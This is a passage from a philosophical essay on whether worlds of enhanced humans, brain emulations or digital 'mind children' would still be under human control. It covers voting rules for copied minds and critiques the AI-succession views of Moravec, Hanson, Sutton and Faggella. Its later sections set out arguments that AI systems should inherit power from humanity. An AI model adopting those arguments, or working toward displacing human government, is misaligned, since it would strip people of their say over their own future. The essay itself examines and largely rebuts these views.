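The large group is safer in one respect, because a plot among eighty-three million people would need far more of them to keep quiet than a plot among a few executives. Its members will disagree among themselves, and some will have unenhanced parents, spouses and friends.

If a general seizes power with a robot army, almost everyone can see that he has no right to it. An enhanced one per cent could justify its rule by pointing to a long record of being right, and many of the people it ruled might agree. That would make resistance less likely, even though Estlund's objection applies to both the general and the one per cent.

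An advantage built into a person's body is also harder to take away. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing the strongest systems among several parties, and having governments buy from more than one supplier. Those measures would work against people enhanced only by AI assistants, but not against someone enhanced genetically, because engineers can't inspect a person's loyalties and no government could decently remove a person's intelligence. An implant would fall somewhere in between, since a surgeon could take it out, but most people would be horrified by a state that forced anyone to have the operation.

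Governments can do more about AI systems than about enhanced minds. If the AI systems that replace soldiers and officials obeyed an enhanced one per cent, the public could not enforce a constitutional right to remove that group from power. The enhanced would have to win votes, as clever people do now, if those systems obeyed an elected government instead.

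## Uploads: Robin Hanson's society of brain emulations

Unlike an enhanced voter, who still has one body and one vote, an upload could copy herself overnight, and both copies would remember her childhood and turn up to vote. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy that runs almost entirely on such copies, which he calls "ems". The ems all remember having been human. Whether humanity controls their world depends on whether uploads belong to humanity and on how their votes count.

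### What an emulation would need

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as a model that gives the same outputs as the original by any means, and an emulation as one that also reproduces the internal causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

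To emulate a particular brain, researchers would need a scan, a functional model and a powerful enough computer.

Scans at this level of detail destroy the brain. Technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Recent work on young zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. The images would take up at least 2 zettabytes before compression, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

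A functional model describes what each neuron does with the signals it receives. Researchers fit these models to recordings from living brains, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

| Animal | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | Complete | About half |
| Fruit fly | Complete for both sexes | Tens of thousands |
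| Young zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly uncorrected | About a million, or 1% |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Small patches, in patients |

Computing power may be the smallest obstacle to copying a brain. Researchers have already run networks of very simple neurons that approach the size of a human brain, and *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. But a network of the right size isn't a copy of anyone's brain if its connections are made up. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports on a scientific review that makes this point and argues that the main limit on copying a living person's brain is how completely scientists can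 measure it.

### A wiring map and a working mind

In September 2026, researchers published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons.

A map like this is not enough to simulate a brain. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that such a map shows where each wire runs and how often it touches its neighbours, but not how strong the signal is or how learning changes it. Researchers have to supply the rest. A 2024 model of the fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same firing threshold because nobody could measure them all. It still predicted which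 neurons make a fly extend its proboscis when it tastes sugar. Some, but not all, of the model's predictions held up in living flies.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body, and its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It says the team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand and that learning and hormonal changes are largely missing. It also warns against treating the demonstration as proof that a brain's structure is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

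The rebuttal *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that the brain model only sends commands such as "go forward" or "groom", and pre-trained controllers move the legs. A script with a few rules (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed) would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* also rejects the claim and asks the field to agree on what would count as success.

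The roundworm has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but they still can't emulate its brain activity. Davy Deng, a doctoral student whose talk the McGovern Institute describes, concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information, although the fly model suggests that it contains quite a lot. For a human upload, the missing information might be the most important part. If people store memories partly in the strength of the connections between their neurons, and the scan doesn't capture that strength, the upload might think like a human being but not remember the scanned person's life.

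The startup Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human brain, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Human uploads therefore look distant, unless AI greatly speeds up the research.

### Life among the ems

Hanson assumes that emulation becomes cheap before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. He presents the book as a forecast of what would happen if nobody prevented it, and doesn't recommend the outcome.

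In Hanson's scenario, employers copy the most productive workers, so most brain emulations, or ems, are copies of a few hundred people. He calls the copies of one original a clan. Because employers can always make another copy of a good worker, competition pushes wages down to roughly the cost of keeping an em running. The economy doubles every month or so, mainly because the number of ems grows.

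Ems run at different speeds, and faster ones need more hardware. A typical em thinks about 1,000 times as fast as a biological human, so it experiences nearly three years in one day. Hanson thinks the era might last only a year or two by the calendar, or a thousand years or more for a typical em, before something else replaces it.

Biological humans can't compete for jobs in this economy, so they retire. Those who own shares or land grow rich as the economy expands, and the rest depend on charity or on insurance they bought earlier.

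### Who controls Hanson's world

Every clan starts with a human being, so if the membership rule admits anyone who is human by origin, all the ems belong to humanity and a government of ems is a human government. But if the ems came from 500 founders, those founders would be only one in 16.6 million of the people alive, and employers would have chosen them because they were good at their jobs. Making a billion copies of one lawyer wouldn't make her more representative of the people who were never copied, so the sufficiency rule would have to determine whether the 500 founders are enough of humanity.

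If uploads don't count as human, the only candidates for control are the retired owners. Shareholders can normally replace a company's managers, so the owners have some formal power. But they would have trouble using it, because a typical upload manager would experience 1,000 years of business between two annual meetings.

The human owners also rely on ems to enforce their property rights. Hanson expects ems to do so because they need the same laws to deal with one another, and because workers today don't usually rob pensioners. These are decent reasons to expect that the humans would have a comfortable retirement. But pensioners today can also vote, and many of the workers are their children. The retired humans in Hanson's world would be wealthy beneficiaries, and what happened to civilisation would depend on the ems.

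### Whether an upload is the same person

Suppose a woman called Maria dies, and technicians scan her brain and start an upload. It has her memories and asks for her husband. There are three main views about who it is.

On the biological view, which philosophers call animalism, Maria was a living human organism. The upload isn't an organism, so it can't be Maria, and it isn't a new human being either. It might still be a person in some wider sense.

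The psychological view holds that Maria was a mind or self, which lasts as long as enough of her memories, intentions and character continue in the right way. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, cites brain transplants as support. Many people think that if surgeons moved Maria's brain into another body and her mind went with it, she would have changed bodies. On this view, the upload could be Maria, but only if a computer can have mental states. If mental states need living tissue, a machine that talks like her is not Maria or anyone else.

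Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), argued that there is no further fact about identity beyond such physical and psychological connections. Once we know how much of Maria's memory and character the upload has, and how it got them, there is nothing left to discover about whether it is "really" her, and we can call it Maria or not. He thought psychological connection is what matters in survival, and that it can come in degrees. Someone who believes in souls would say there is a further fact, but that fact would not show up in a brain scan.

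A second copy makes the psychological view harder to hold. Two uploads that live in different cities can't both be the same person as Maria, because then they would be the same person as each other. Many philosophers therefore add that a person survives only if she has exactly one successor.

| View | One upload of Maria | Two uploads of Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Neither Maria nor a new human | The same |
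| Psychological, if computers can have minds | Maria | Two new people, if survival requires a single successor |
| Psychological, if minds need living tissue | Neither Maria nor anyone else | The same |
| No further fact | Has what matters in survival; the name is a choice | Both have what matters |

The rule about single successors would be strange as law, because Maria's upload could own her house on Monday and lose it on Tuesday if someone in another building started a second copy. Parfit's view avoids this problem, but a court would still have to decide who gets the house.

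### What the theory changes about extinction

Sauchelli shows that the choice between these views changes what counts as an existential risk. He assumes that such risks are risks to "us", so we need to know what we are. If everyone on Earth were uploaded and every human body died, an animalist would have to say that humanity was extinct. On the psychological view, if computers can have minds, perhaps no one would have died.

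Sauchelli's own example is less extreme. The environment deteriorates so badly that people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with artificial material. Even under a generous form of animalism, which would also count species that evolved from us, this change would be an extinction, because too little of the organism survives. He suspects that many people who work on existential risk would disagree, in which case they should adopt some version of the psychological view.

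The psychological view also adds risks to the usual list. If continuous memory is essential to survival, an event that erased everyone's memories would kill all eight billion people, even though their bodies would still be alive.

Sauchelli leaves the choice of theory open, but he doubts that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness that makes us who we are. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively take the opposite view, that a human could survive emulation much as a patient survives a coma. Asking Maria's upload wouldn't settle the dispute, since a good imitation of her would also claim to be Maria.

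A human-control test may not need to settle whether an upload of Maria is Maria or a new person. A newborn baby doesn't continue anybody's life, yet she grows up to be a full member of humanity. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they run on and however they came to exist. If so, an upload who is a new person has as strong a claim to consideration as one who is Maria. Equal moral status doesn't automatically give her a vote, but refusing her one would require some other reason.

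Identity matters more for what the upload inherits. If she is Maria, she already has a vote, and taking it away would disenfranchise a citizen. If she is someone new, she can vote only if the admission rule admits her. Under the single-successor view, whether she is Maria would depend on how many copies were running, so a sensible electoral law should probably ignore that view.

### From one voter to 8.3 billion

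Suppose an upload copies herself once a month, and so does every copy. After 33 months there would be 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, of them, more than the 8.3 billion biological humans alive in 2026. That is less time than one term of many parliaments. If 500 founders doubled their numbers monthly, as the economy does in Hanson's scenario, they would pass 8.3 billion after 24 months.

In *Strange Intelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes how duplication could distort an election much sooner. A wealthy "Robo-Elon" creates a million duplicates of himself just in time to register for the November vote. The duplicates seem to deserve the same rights as Robo-Elon, since nobody should be able to create an oppressed version of himself to do the housework. They aren't fully equal to him unless they can vote, but then he may have bought the election. Schwitzgebel is writing about AI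 persons in general, but a rich upload could do the same.

Bostrom and Shulman argue that if people can manufacture loyal voters in bulk, a democracy has to either change its rule of one person, one vote or control the creation of new minds.

Political parties also win elections by gathering like-minded voters, but they have to persuade people who could say no. Robo-Elon can instead make a million copies of someone who already agrees with him. The copies may change their minds over time, though probably not before the election.

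The table applies four possible rules to Robo-Elon, assuming he takes full advantage of each one and no copy dies. Under the last rule, he and each of his copies may make one copy a year.

| Rule | Votes this November | Votes seven years later |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 1,000,001 | 1,000,001 or more |
| One vote per original | 1 | 1 |
| One vote split among the copies | 1 in total | 1 in total |
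| Seven-year wait | 1 | 1,000,001 |
| One copy per person per year | 2 | 256 |

### One vote per original

The simplest remedy is to give each original one vote, which all the copies share. Robo-Elon then gains no votes by copying himself. If the copies disagree, they could vote among themselves and cast their shared vote for whichever side wins.

This is reasonable the morning after copying, when the duplicates differ by a few hours of memory, but it becomes less so as they live separate lives. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI scientist, Shriya, whose duplicate stays at home with a baby while she works late at the lab. After 20 years the two might disagree about childcare, taxes and much else. If Shriya had a thousand copies and 501 of them were scientists, the 499 who looked after children could lose every internal vote.

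In Hanson's world, the rule would give billions of ems a total of 500 votes, while the retired humans would have billions. Biological humans would keep control, which is what some people want from a human-control test. But they would govern a workforce that had almost no say in the laws it lived under, an outcome the all-subjected principle was meant to prevent.

The rule also needs a definition of an original. Schwitzgebel points out that a duplicator could add random or deliberate changes, so there is no sharp line between copying someone and creating someone new. An upload who wanted more votes could alter each copy until it no longer counted as a copy. Two uploads might blend their minds to make a child, and a mind that wasn't copied from any person would have no human original.

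### Splitting the vote

Another option is to divide the original's vote equally among the copies. Each of Shriya's thousand copies would cast a thousandth of a vote, so the 499 parents would contribute 0.499 of a vote to their side instead of nothing. This is better than letting the clan's majority decide the whole vote, and it still gives nobody a reason to make copies for an election.

But the copies may lose voting power through a decision they did not make. Shriya-2 remembers deciding to make a copy, but if another were made next year without her consent, her vote would shrink again. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone with access to a computer could copy a digital mind against its will. If a thief copied a dissident 99 times, altered the copies to support the government and registered them, she would keep one hundredth of her vote and the thief would in effect control the rest.

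A split could consider how far the copies have diverged. Schwitzgebel considers a similar idea about death, which seems less tragic if a nearly identical duplicate survives, and more tragic the longer the two have lived apart. A copy might begin with a tiny share and earn a full vote over several decades. That would treat Shriya-2 more fairly, but without a limit on copying, it would also let a patient clan take over eventually.

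### Waiting periods

A waiting period would stop the plot before the November election. Schwitzgebel thinks 18 years would be excessive for a mind that is already mature, and suggests seven years, a typical wait for immigrants who want citizenship. He still expects political chaos after a few election cycles, because all million duplicates would eventually qualify.

Fast uploads also raise the question of whether to count the seven years by the calendar or by the upload's own experience of time. Counting by the calendar would be absurdly harsh, since an em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 7,000 years before its first election. If its own experience counted, it would qualify in about two and a half calendar days, which would hardly delay Robo-Elon at all.

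Measuring the wait in calendar time is still better for preventing a takeover, because it gives everyone else time to notice the copies and respond. But the wait only delays a takeover, and someone has to use that time to decide how many copies there should be.

### Limits on copying

Limiting copying avoids having to discount anyone's vote, but the limit has to be strict. Schwitzgebel calculates that even if every AI person could divide only once a year, the population could grow a thousandfold in a decade. At that rate, one upload and its copies would outnumber biological humans in 33 years, compared with 33 months if they divided monthly.

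Schwitzgebel considers making reproduction as slow and costly for AI persons as it is for human parents, though he admits they might find this needlessly restrictive. A quota could have a similar effect. Annual births now equal about 1.6% of the human population. If uploads could add copies at that rate and none died, their numbers would double in about 44 years.

Uploads could fairly complain that biological parents don't need a licence to have children. Bostrom and Shulman think reproductive freedom needs adapting for minds with a superhuman ability to reproduce. This seems right for minds whose numbers can double every month, since no city could build schools or pay benefits fast enough. But the quota should restrict how fast uploads multiply, not which political views they hold.

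It would also take extensive surveillance. Officials would have to know what was running on privately owned computers, which could reveal people's work, their conversations and, in an upload's case, their thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that examines a machine, reports any crime and discards its memory of everything else. People would have to trust whoever wrote the inspector's code, so Bostrom and Shulman also suggest making it public.

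Some people would break the quota anyway, so Bostrom and Shulman would allow governments to limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if the copies had the same moral status as everyone else. Otherwise, anyone who got away with the copying would keep the extra votes. But this limit would punish the copies for something their maker did. A fair compromise would be to fine or imprison the maker and let the copies gain full voting rights gradually over a few decades.

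Of these remedies, a limit on copying seems the best foundation. Changing only the weight of votes could permanently leave billions of people with almost no say. A limit mostly prevents the problem before those people exist, and someone who never exists isn't disenfranchised. A waiting period and a temporary vote discount could then deal with violations of the limit. The arrangement would fail, though, if one large country allowed unlimited copying and then demanded a say in world decisions proportional to its population.

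### Fast voters and slow voters

Even with equal numbers and equal votes, fast uploads would have an advantage. In a four-week election campaign, an em running at 1,000 times human speed would have about 77 years to read, argue and plan. If it asked a biological candidate a question and the answer took ten minutes, the wait would feel like a week. The fast ems would probably talk mainly to one another, and they could agree on a programme before most humans had heard of the problem.

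Uploads could also think in parallel. Hanson imagines people making a thousand temporary duplicates to consider a hard decision, such as whom to marry. If 900 of them reached the same conclusion, the original would take their advice and the duplicates would end. A politician who could do this with every clause of a treaty would be very hard to outwit.

Schwitzgebel asks whether a mind that runs at a hundredth of normal speed, and so has a hundredth of the experiences in a year, should get a hundredth of a vote. One defense is that each hour of experience under a law should count equally. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so under this rule the fast em would get 1,000 votes for each vote a biological human gets. But speed costs money, so anyone who could afford more hardware could buy more votes. It would be better to ignore speed when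 counting votes, just as elections now ignore how long each voter has thought about the question.

The remaining problem is that fast ems would have more time to deliberate than biological humans. A legislature could require every proposal to stay open for several calendar weeks and hold its debates at human speed. Fast ems would have good reason to object, since a bad law that took a month to repeal would feel to them as if it had lasted a lifetime. But uploads can slow down or pause while they wait, and biological humans can't speed up, so it seems fair for the uploads to do most of the adjusting. The public could compensate them for the work they lose by slowing down. Emergencies would still be a problem, because a crisis among the ems might be over before a human parliament could meet. Whoever had the power to act before then would need strict limits on what they could decide, and would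 have to justify their decisions afterwards at a speed everyone could follow.

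## Digital minds as humanity's descendants

Unlike uploads, which start from a person's brain, other digital minds would not be copies of anyone. Several well-known writers on AI argue that these minds could still be humanity's children and should one day inherit the future. If so, a world they governed might still be under human control, much as France stays French when a new generation takes over.

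### Four proposals for AI heirs

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its usual name in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In extracts collected by organism.earth, he foresees a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and compares the machines of his day to newborns that need a parent's care. In his talk *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he predicts four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade, with machines surpassing people in mind and body after about fifty years. He calls such machines children because they will "grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values", as quoted by the bookseller Blackwell's.

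Moravec forecast that living humans would retire. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) describes this as a "long, idyllic retirement" that could start as early as 2050. In an archive of predictions kept by Elon University, Moravec says fully automated industry would create enough wealth for retirement to "begin at birth". *Superhumanism*, Platt's interview for Wired, reports that Moravec expected robots to displace humans as the dominant form of life but wasn't worried, because he thought the robots would love us.

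Hanson, who described the society of ems, argues in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that human-level AI systems will be "literally our descendants". He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their own behaviour and their descendants'. By this definition, he argues, most human "genes" have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. He says that developers are now giving AI systems human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and respect for law, and that these systems will pass the tendencies on when they help build better ones. He thinks living people should pass on what they value, as parents do, and then leave their descendants free to choose what to become.

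Hanson also accuses people who fear AI of a double standard. He says nobody expects to control their great-grandchildren's values or win every conflict with them, and asks why anyone should demand this with AI.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, thinks a succession will happen whether or not anyone approves. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel this argument:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
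2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps. The last one is less certain than Sutton makes it sound, since the most intelligent people today seldom run governments. But humans did come to dominate less intelligent animals, so Sutton may be right if the gap in intelligence becomes large enough.

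The successors Sutton describes could include "augmented humans" as well as AI systems. According to Amii, a research institute he advises, he has spoken of learning to "create (or become)" beings of greater intelligence, so some people alive today might become successors themselves. He told Patel that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he urged people to embrace AI with courage and pride and to prefer decentralised cooperation to central control based on fear.

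Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, sets the most demanding condition, which is that developers should aim for a "worthy successor". *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) reports that he defines this as an intelligence "so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" govern and decide the future of life. Under this definition, humans would have to judge beforehand whether a machine was good enough, and would have no part in government after the handover. London Futurists, a podcast that interviewed him, describes a coming political argument about whether to create an AI with godlike powers "and if so, under what conditions".

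### Five ways to be descended from humans

A digital mind might be called humanity's descendant because humans made it, because it learned from human culture, because it shares human values, because it continues the life of a particular person, or because humans have accepted it as their heir. Some of these reasons can apply to a digital mind when others don't.

Suppose AI systems, without human help, design a new kind of learning machine, and a couple in Lagos adopt one and name her Ada. She starts out knowing almost nothing. For 18 years she lives with them in a robot body, goes to the local school, makes friends and argues with her parents. The table compares her with a current language model.

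| Sense of descent | Present language model | Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Made by humans | Yes | Only indirectly, since AI systems designed her |
| Trained on human culture | Yes, on text from a great many people | Yes, but mostly from one family and one city |
| Shares human values | It can describe and follow many of them; whether it holds any is disputed | Probably, though she may reject some of her parents' values |
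| Continuous with a particular person | No | No |
| Accepted as an heir | By very few people | By her parents, and perhaps by nobody else |

Most people would probably think Ada is more like a child than the language model is, even though humans made the model and didn't make her. The model has the better claim to be an heir of human culture as a whole, because it learned from far more of it. Unlike Ada or the model, an upload of Ada's adoptive mother would be continuous with a particular person, but her neighbours might still refuse to accept it as anyone's heir.

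Hanson's argument depends mostly on culture. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a blog post replying to him, objects that he has merged cultural and genetic inheritance. AI systems inherit memes, the ideas and habits that people copy from one another, but not DNA. The post suggests that resistance to AI may be one lineage's response to competition from another, rather than an evolutionary mistake.

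The objection is right that AI systems are not humanity's biological descendants, but belonging to a family doesn't require biological descent. A couple who adopt a baby pass on their culture and none of their DNA, and the baby is still their child. Hanson's definition instead fails because it includes too many people. If passing on culture is enough to make someone a descendant, a teacher has thousands of descendants, most of whom have never thought of themselves as her heirs. The adopted baby belongs to the family because the couple took her in, and nobody has yet taken in AI systems on humanity's behalf.

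Sutton expects future AI to learn mainly from its own experience instead of human data, which also weakens Hanson's case. A system that learned physics, trade and persuasion by trial and error might take little from human art or law, even if humans built the first version. It would then be humanity's descendant mainly in the sense that a company's products are the company's descendants.

Descent through culture does not amount to control either. Roman children learned from Greek tutors and Roman poets imitated Greek ones, but Rome still ruled Greece. Shared values give the excluded population more reason to be content, since a foreign governor who wants exactly what the islanders want may rule them well. But the islanders still could not remove the governor if either side changed its mind.

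Acceptance is different because it is something people do, and it could work as a rule for who counts as humanity. Sutton seems to favour it. He told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to regard AI systems as offspring and celebrate their achievements or to be horrified by them. But "our" could mean a laboratory, a country or everyone alive. Faggella's definition raises the same difficulty with "you", because a machine that he would gladly put in charge might appal someone else. His successor also wouldn't strictly need to be a descendant, since a sufficiently good alien would qualify if worth is enough.

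### How far the analogy with children goes

Hanson is right that parents lose control. A woman of 90 lives under laws made mostly by younger people and may dislike many of those laws, just as her parents would have disliked many of the laws she voted for. If human control required every generation to stay in charge of its successors, no society would ever have been under human control.

*Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* reconstructs how Hanson gets from this to a charge of prejudice. People who worry about AI think that AI systems are more likely than future humans to kill everyone, overthrow governments or create a worthless future. Hanson disagrees, so he attributes their extra fear to partiality towards their own group. The essay treats this disagreement about risk as crucial, because treating AI systems differently isn't a double standard if they really are more dangerous than future humans.

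AI systems might not learn restraint the way children do. Children grow up among equals, and a boy who hits other children soon meets someone who hits back. For many years he also depends on adults who are bigger than he is, and even as a grown man he is weaker than any ten of his neighbours together. A powerful AI system might never have been weak enough to need anyone's patience. Sutton's decentralised cooperation would give AI systems equals who might restrain one another, but this might not protect humans, just as rules that stop powerful nations from attacking each other haven't always protected the people they colonised.

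Children also resemble their parents without anyone designing them to. A child may not choose the career their parents hoped for, but will almost certainly feel pain, want friends and mind being lied to. Sutton himself sees AI as a break with this kind of inheritance. He calls humans, animals and plants "replicators", which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people can design an AI and change it in different ways and at different speeds.

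Designers could make digital heirs better than children as well as worse. Patel compares the task to giving children "good robust values" so that they behave decently if they ever hold power, without planning their careers. Sutton asks whether there are values that everyone could agree on. Patel doubts it, but says this doesn't stop people from teaching children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. That is a good answer, since parents can teach a child not to hurt others without having a theory of ethics, but it is harder to apply to a mind whose range of possible motives is much wider than a child's.

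Hanson dislikes this kind of planning. In Quillette, he says that people who insist on "aligned" AI want it "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". Lantz reports in *Tales from the Drift Wars* that when a woman named Katja worried that AI systems might want only profit, Hanson answered that people already want profit. But people who want profit usually want other things too, such as their children's affection, and these limit what they will do for money.

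His complaint about slavery deserves more attention because Moravec's mind children begin as servants. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) imagines early robots that act for people as "literal-minded slaves". If such machines could suffer, making them would be little like having children. Humans could keep control without making such machines, though. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm's point that self-control is usually good while control over others, as in slavery, is not. People could refuse to build minds for servitude and also refuse to be governed by digital minds.

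Digital minds might also take over from today's adults faster than children do. About 130 million people turn 18 each year and join almost six billion other adults, so each new group makes up roughly 2% of the adult population. At that rate, people who are children now, or not yet born, will become a majority of adults in 25 to 30 years. Throughout that time, their parents can still vote and argue with them. Digital minds might take over the same positions within a few years, or faster if their makers could copy them freely.

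Finally, young adults expect to grow old. A man of 30 who votes to cut pensions knows that he may need one himself, which helps to protect the woman of 90 even from people who don't love her. Ada will never become a biological human, so she and her successors would not have this reason to look after retired humans. Moravec's idyllic retirement would depend on affection, on design or on rules that the robots chose to keep.

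Hanson compares AI to people leaving for space. He says it would be a mistake to forbid people to leave Earth on the grounds that space people might one day outnumber Earth people, since the space people would be our descendants too. But the people who stayed behind would keep the Earth, whereas AI systems would work in the same economy as everyone else and might compete for the same land and electricity. Hanson concedes that some hostility to space might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to it. Nearly everyone is in that position with AI, because hardly anyone will personally help design it.

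### Whether succession is a form of extinction

Torres calls these ideas "pro-extinctionism". Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out without leaving successors. Someone who promises to prevent human extinction may mean only final extinction, especially if, like Ord, they use "humanity" in a sense that can include posthuman successors. Torres thinks this misleads listeners who assume the speaker wants people like them to survive.

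Some advocates accept human extinction. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium that Faggella held in New York in September 2025, attended by staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Over drinks, a researcher from a major AI company said it was fine if humans didn't survive, because AI systems had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. A library would preserve the human spirit in much the same sense, but few people would accept that as a substitute for living descendants.

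The charge fits others less well. Torres applies it to Yudkowsky, who said he would trade all of humanity for superintelligences that care about one another and enjoy themselves, if that were the only reliable way to get them. But he was describing a hypothetical trade, not a plan, and he has also called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of AI research. Sutton wants change to be voluntary, and Moravec imagines humans as retired but still alive.

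Moravec answered this charge long before Torres made it. In a 1995 interview archived by Elon University, he says the robots "won't mean our extinction any more than a new generation of children" means the extinction of its parents. The comparison is plausible only if everyone alive gets to live out a full life. Even then, unlike adults who die today, the last retired humans would leave no other humans behind. Some philosophers would object to such an ending only if it involved suffering or early deaths, so they might find nothing wrong with people freely choosing to have no more children. Others would mourn the loss of the species even if it happened gently.

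Faggella replies that it would be silly to tie morality forever to "23 chromosomes". As Vox reports his talk, consciousness is like a flame and humanity is the torch that carries it, and AI might carry it much further. The reporter answers that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This answer is incomplete, because a happy digital mind's life would be valuable to that mind too. But it does show that Faggella's picture is missing something. Enjoying the future more than humans do wouldn't give a mind the right to replace them, just as a family doesn't get the right to move into a house because they would be happier there than its owners.

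Sutton warns against a feeling of "entitlement", the idea that humans were here first and should always have things their way. He also told Patel that most people have little influence over nuclear weapons or even their own governments, so they would lose less than they think. Both points have some force. But people can claim a say in their government because they have to live under it, regardless of who was here first. And if most people have too little control now, that is a reason to give them more.

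Critics have also suggested that people who build AI find these ideas comforting, because a researcher who fears ending humanity would rather believe she is raising its heirs. That may be true of some researchers, but some people who warn of disaster may likewise enjoy feeling that they alone have understood it, so these motives are weak evidence about who is right.

Extinction is only part of the issue for a human-control test. Moravec's pensioners would be rich, healthy and numerous, but they would have no say in what happened next. The closest comparison may be King Lear, who gives his kingdom to two of his daughters and plans to keep a hundred knights, but the daughters soon decide that he doesn't need them.

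### Who could agree to a handover

Sutton's demand for voluntary change is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If nobody speaks for humanity, nobody can agree to a handover on its behalf. And if the succession is inevitable, agreeing to it means little, because it would happen even if people refused.

He could reply that consent is up to individuals. Each person would decide whether to hire, befriend or merge with an AI, without a world vote. That would protect private choices, but a worker who declines to use AI still couldn't stop her government from relying on it. And millions of private choices could add up to a loss of control that nobody chose, as in gradual disempowerment.

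Suppose the world votes in 2060 on permanently handing government to minds like Ada, and 80% of adults say yes. The losers of an ordinary election have a good reason to accept the result because they may win next time, but the other 20% would not have that reason after a permanent handover. Company law partly solves a similar problem when most shareholders approve a merger, since those who voted against it can often demand a fair price in cash for their shares and invest elsewhere. The 20% would have nowhere else to go. A territory of their own might help them, provided that the digital government kept its promise to leave them alone.

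Requiring unanimity would protect the 20%, but unanimity would almost never happen. In today's population, one refusal per million people would mean about 8,300 refusals. Infants and people with advanced dementia couldn't agree, so guardians would have to answer for them. Advocates of succession could fairly object that this rule would let a few cranks block everyone else. The veto is less extreme than it sounds, however, because people who refused a handover in 2060 could vote again in 2070, while a permanent handover would end that choice. If the handover were urgent, say because digital minds could end a war that human governments couldn't, an ordinary majority could approve a temporary one.

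Even a unanimous vote would bind people who had no part in it. At today's birth rate, about 360,000 babies would be born the next day. Their parents can make many decisions for them, but that authority ends when the children grow up, and this decision would still bind them afterward.

Suppose every adult has freely decided to have no more children, the youngest human alive is 40, and all of them agree that digital minds should take over when the last of them dies. This case avoids the problem because nobody would lose power while alive and no later humans would exist to object. The handover would be authorised, whether or not it was a good end for the species. In Moravec's proposal, by contrast, digital minds take over while humans are still alive.

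### Whether a permanent handover is an exercise of control

A defender of permanent handovers could argue that free people must be able to give power away. If humanity may choose anything except giving up control permanently, then someone is overruling it, perhaps for its own good. People make other choices they can't undo, such as donating a kidney or having a child.

John Stuart Mill thought a contract to sell oneself into slavery should have no force, because the person who makes it gives up the freedom that was supposed to justify letting him choose. A kidney donor, by contrast, goes on making her own decisions. A permanent handover of government is more like the slavery contract, because it gives up all later decisions about government, including any decision about whether the handover was a mistake.

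Control in Chin and colleagues' sense includes being able to reset goals, so the vote of 2060 would be an exercise of control, and control would end when the handover took effect. The vote would explain how humans lost control and might make the loss legitimate, but they would no longer have control.

This assumes that the digital minds aren't part of humanity. If accepting them as heirs makes them members, a supporter could say that humanity would still be governing itself. But admitting someone to a group is different from letting them replace it. When a girl gets the vote at 18, her mother keeps hers. People could accept Ada as a full member of the human family and still refuse to give her generation all the power. When Sutton suggests treating AI systems as offspring, Patel similarly replies that Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them.

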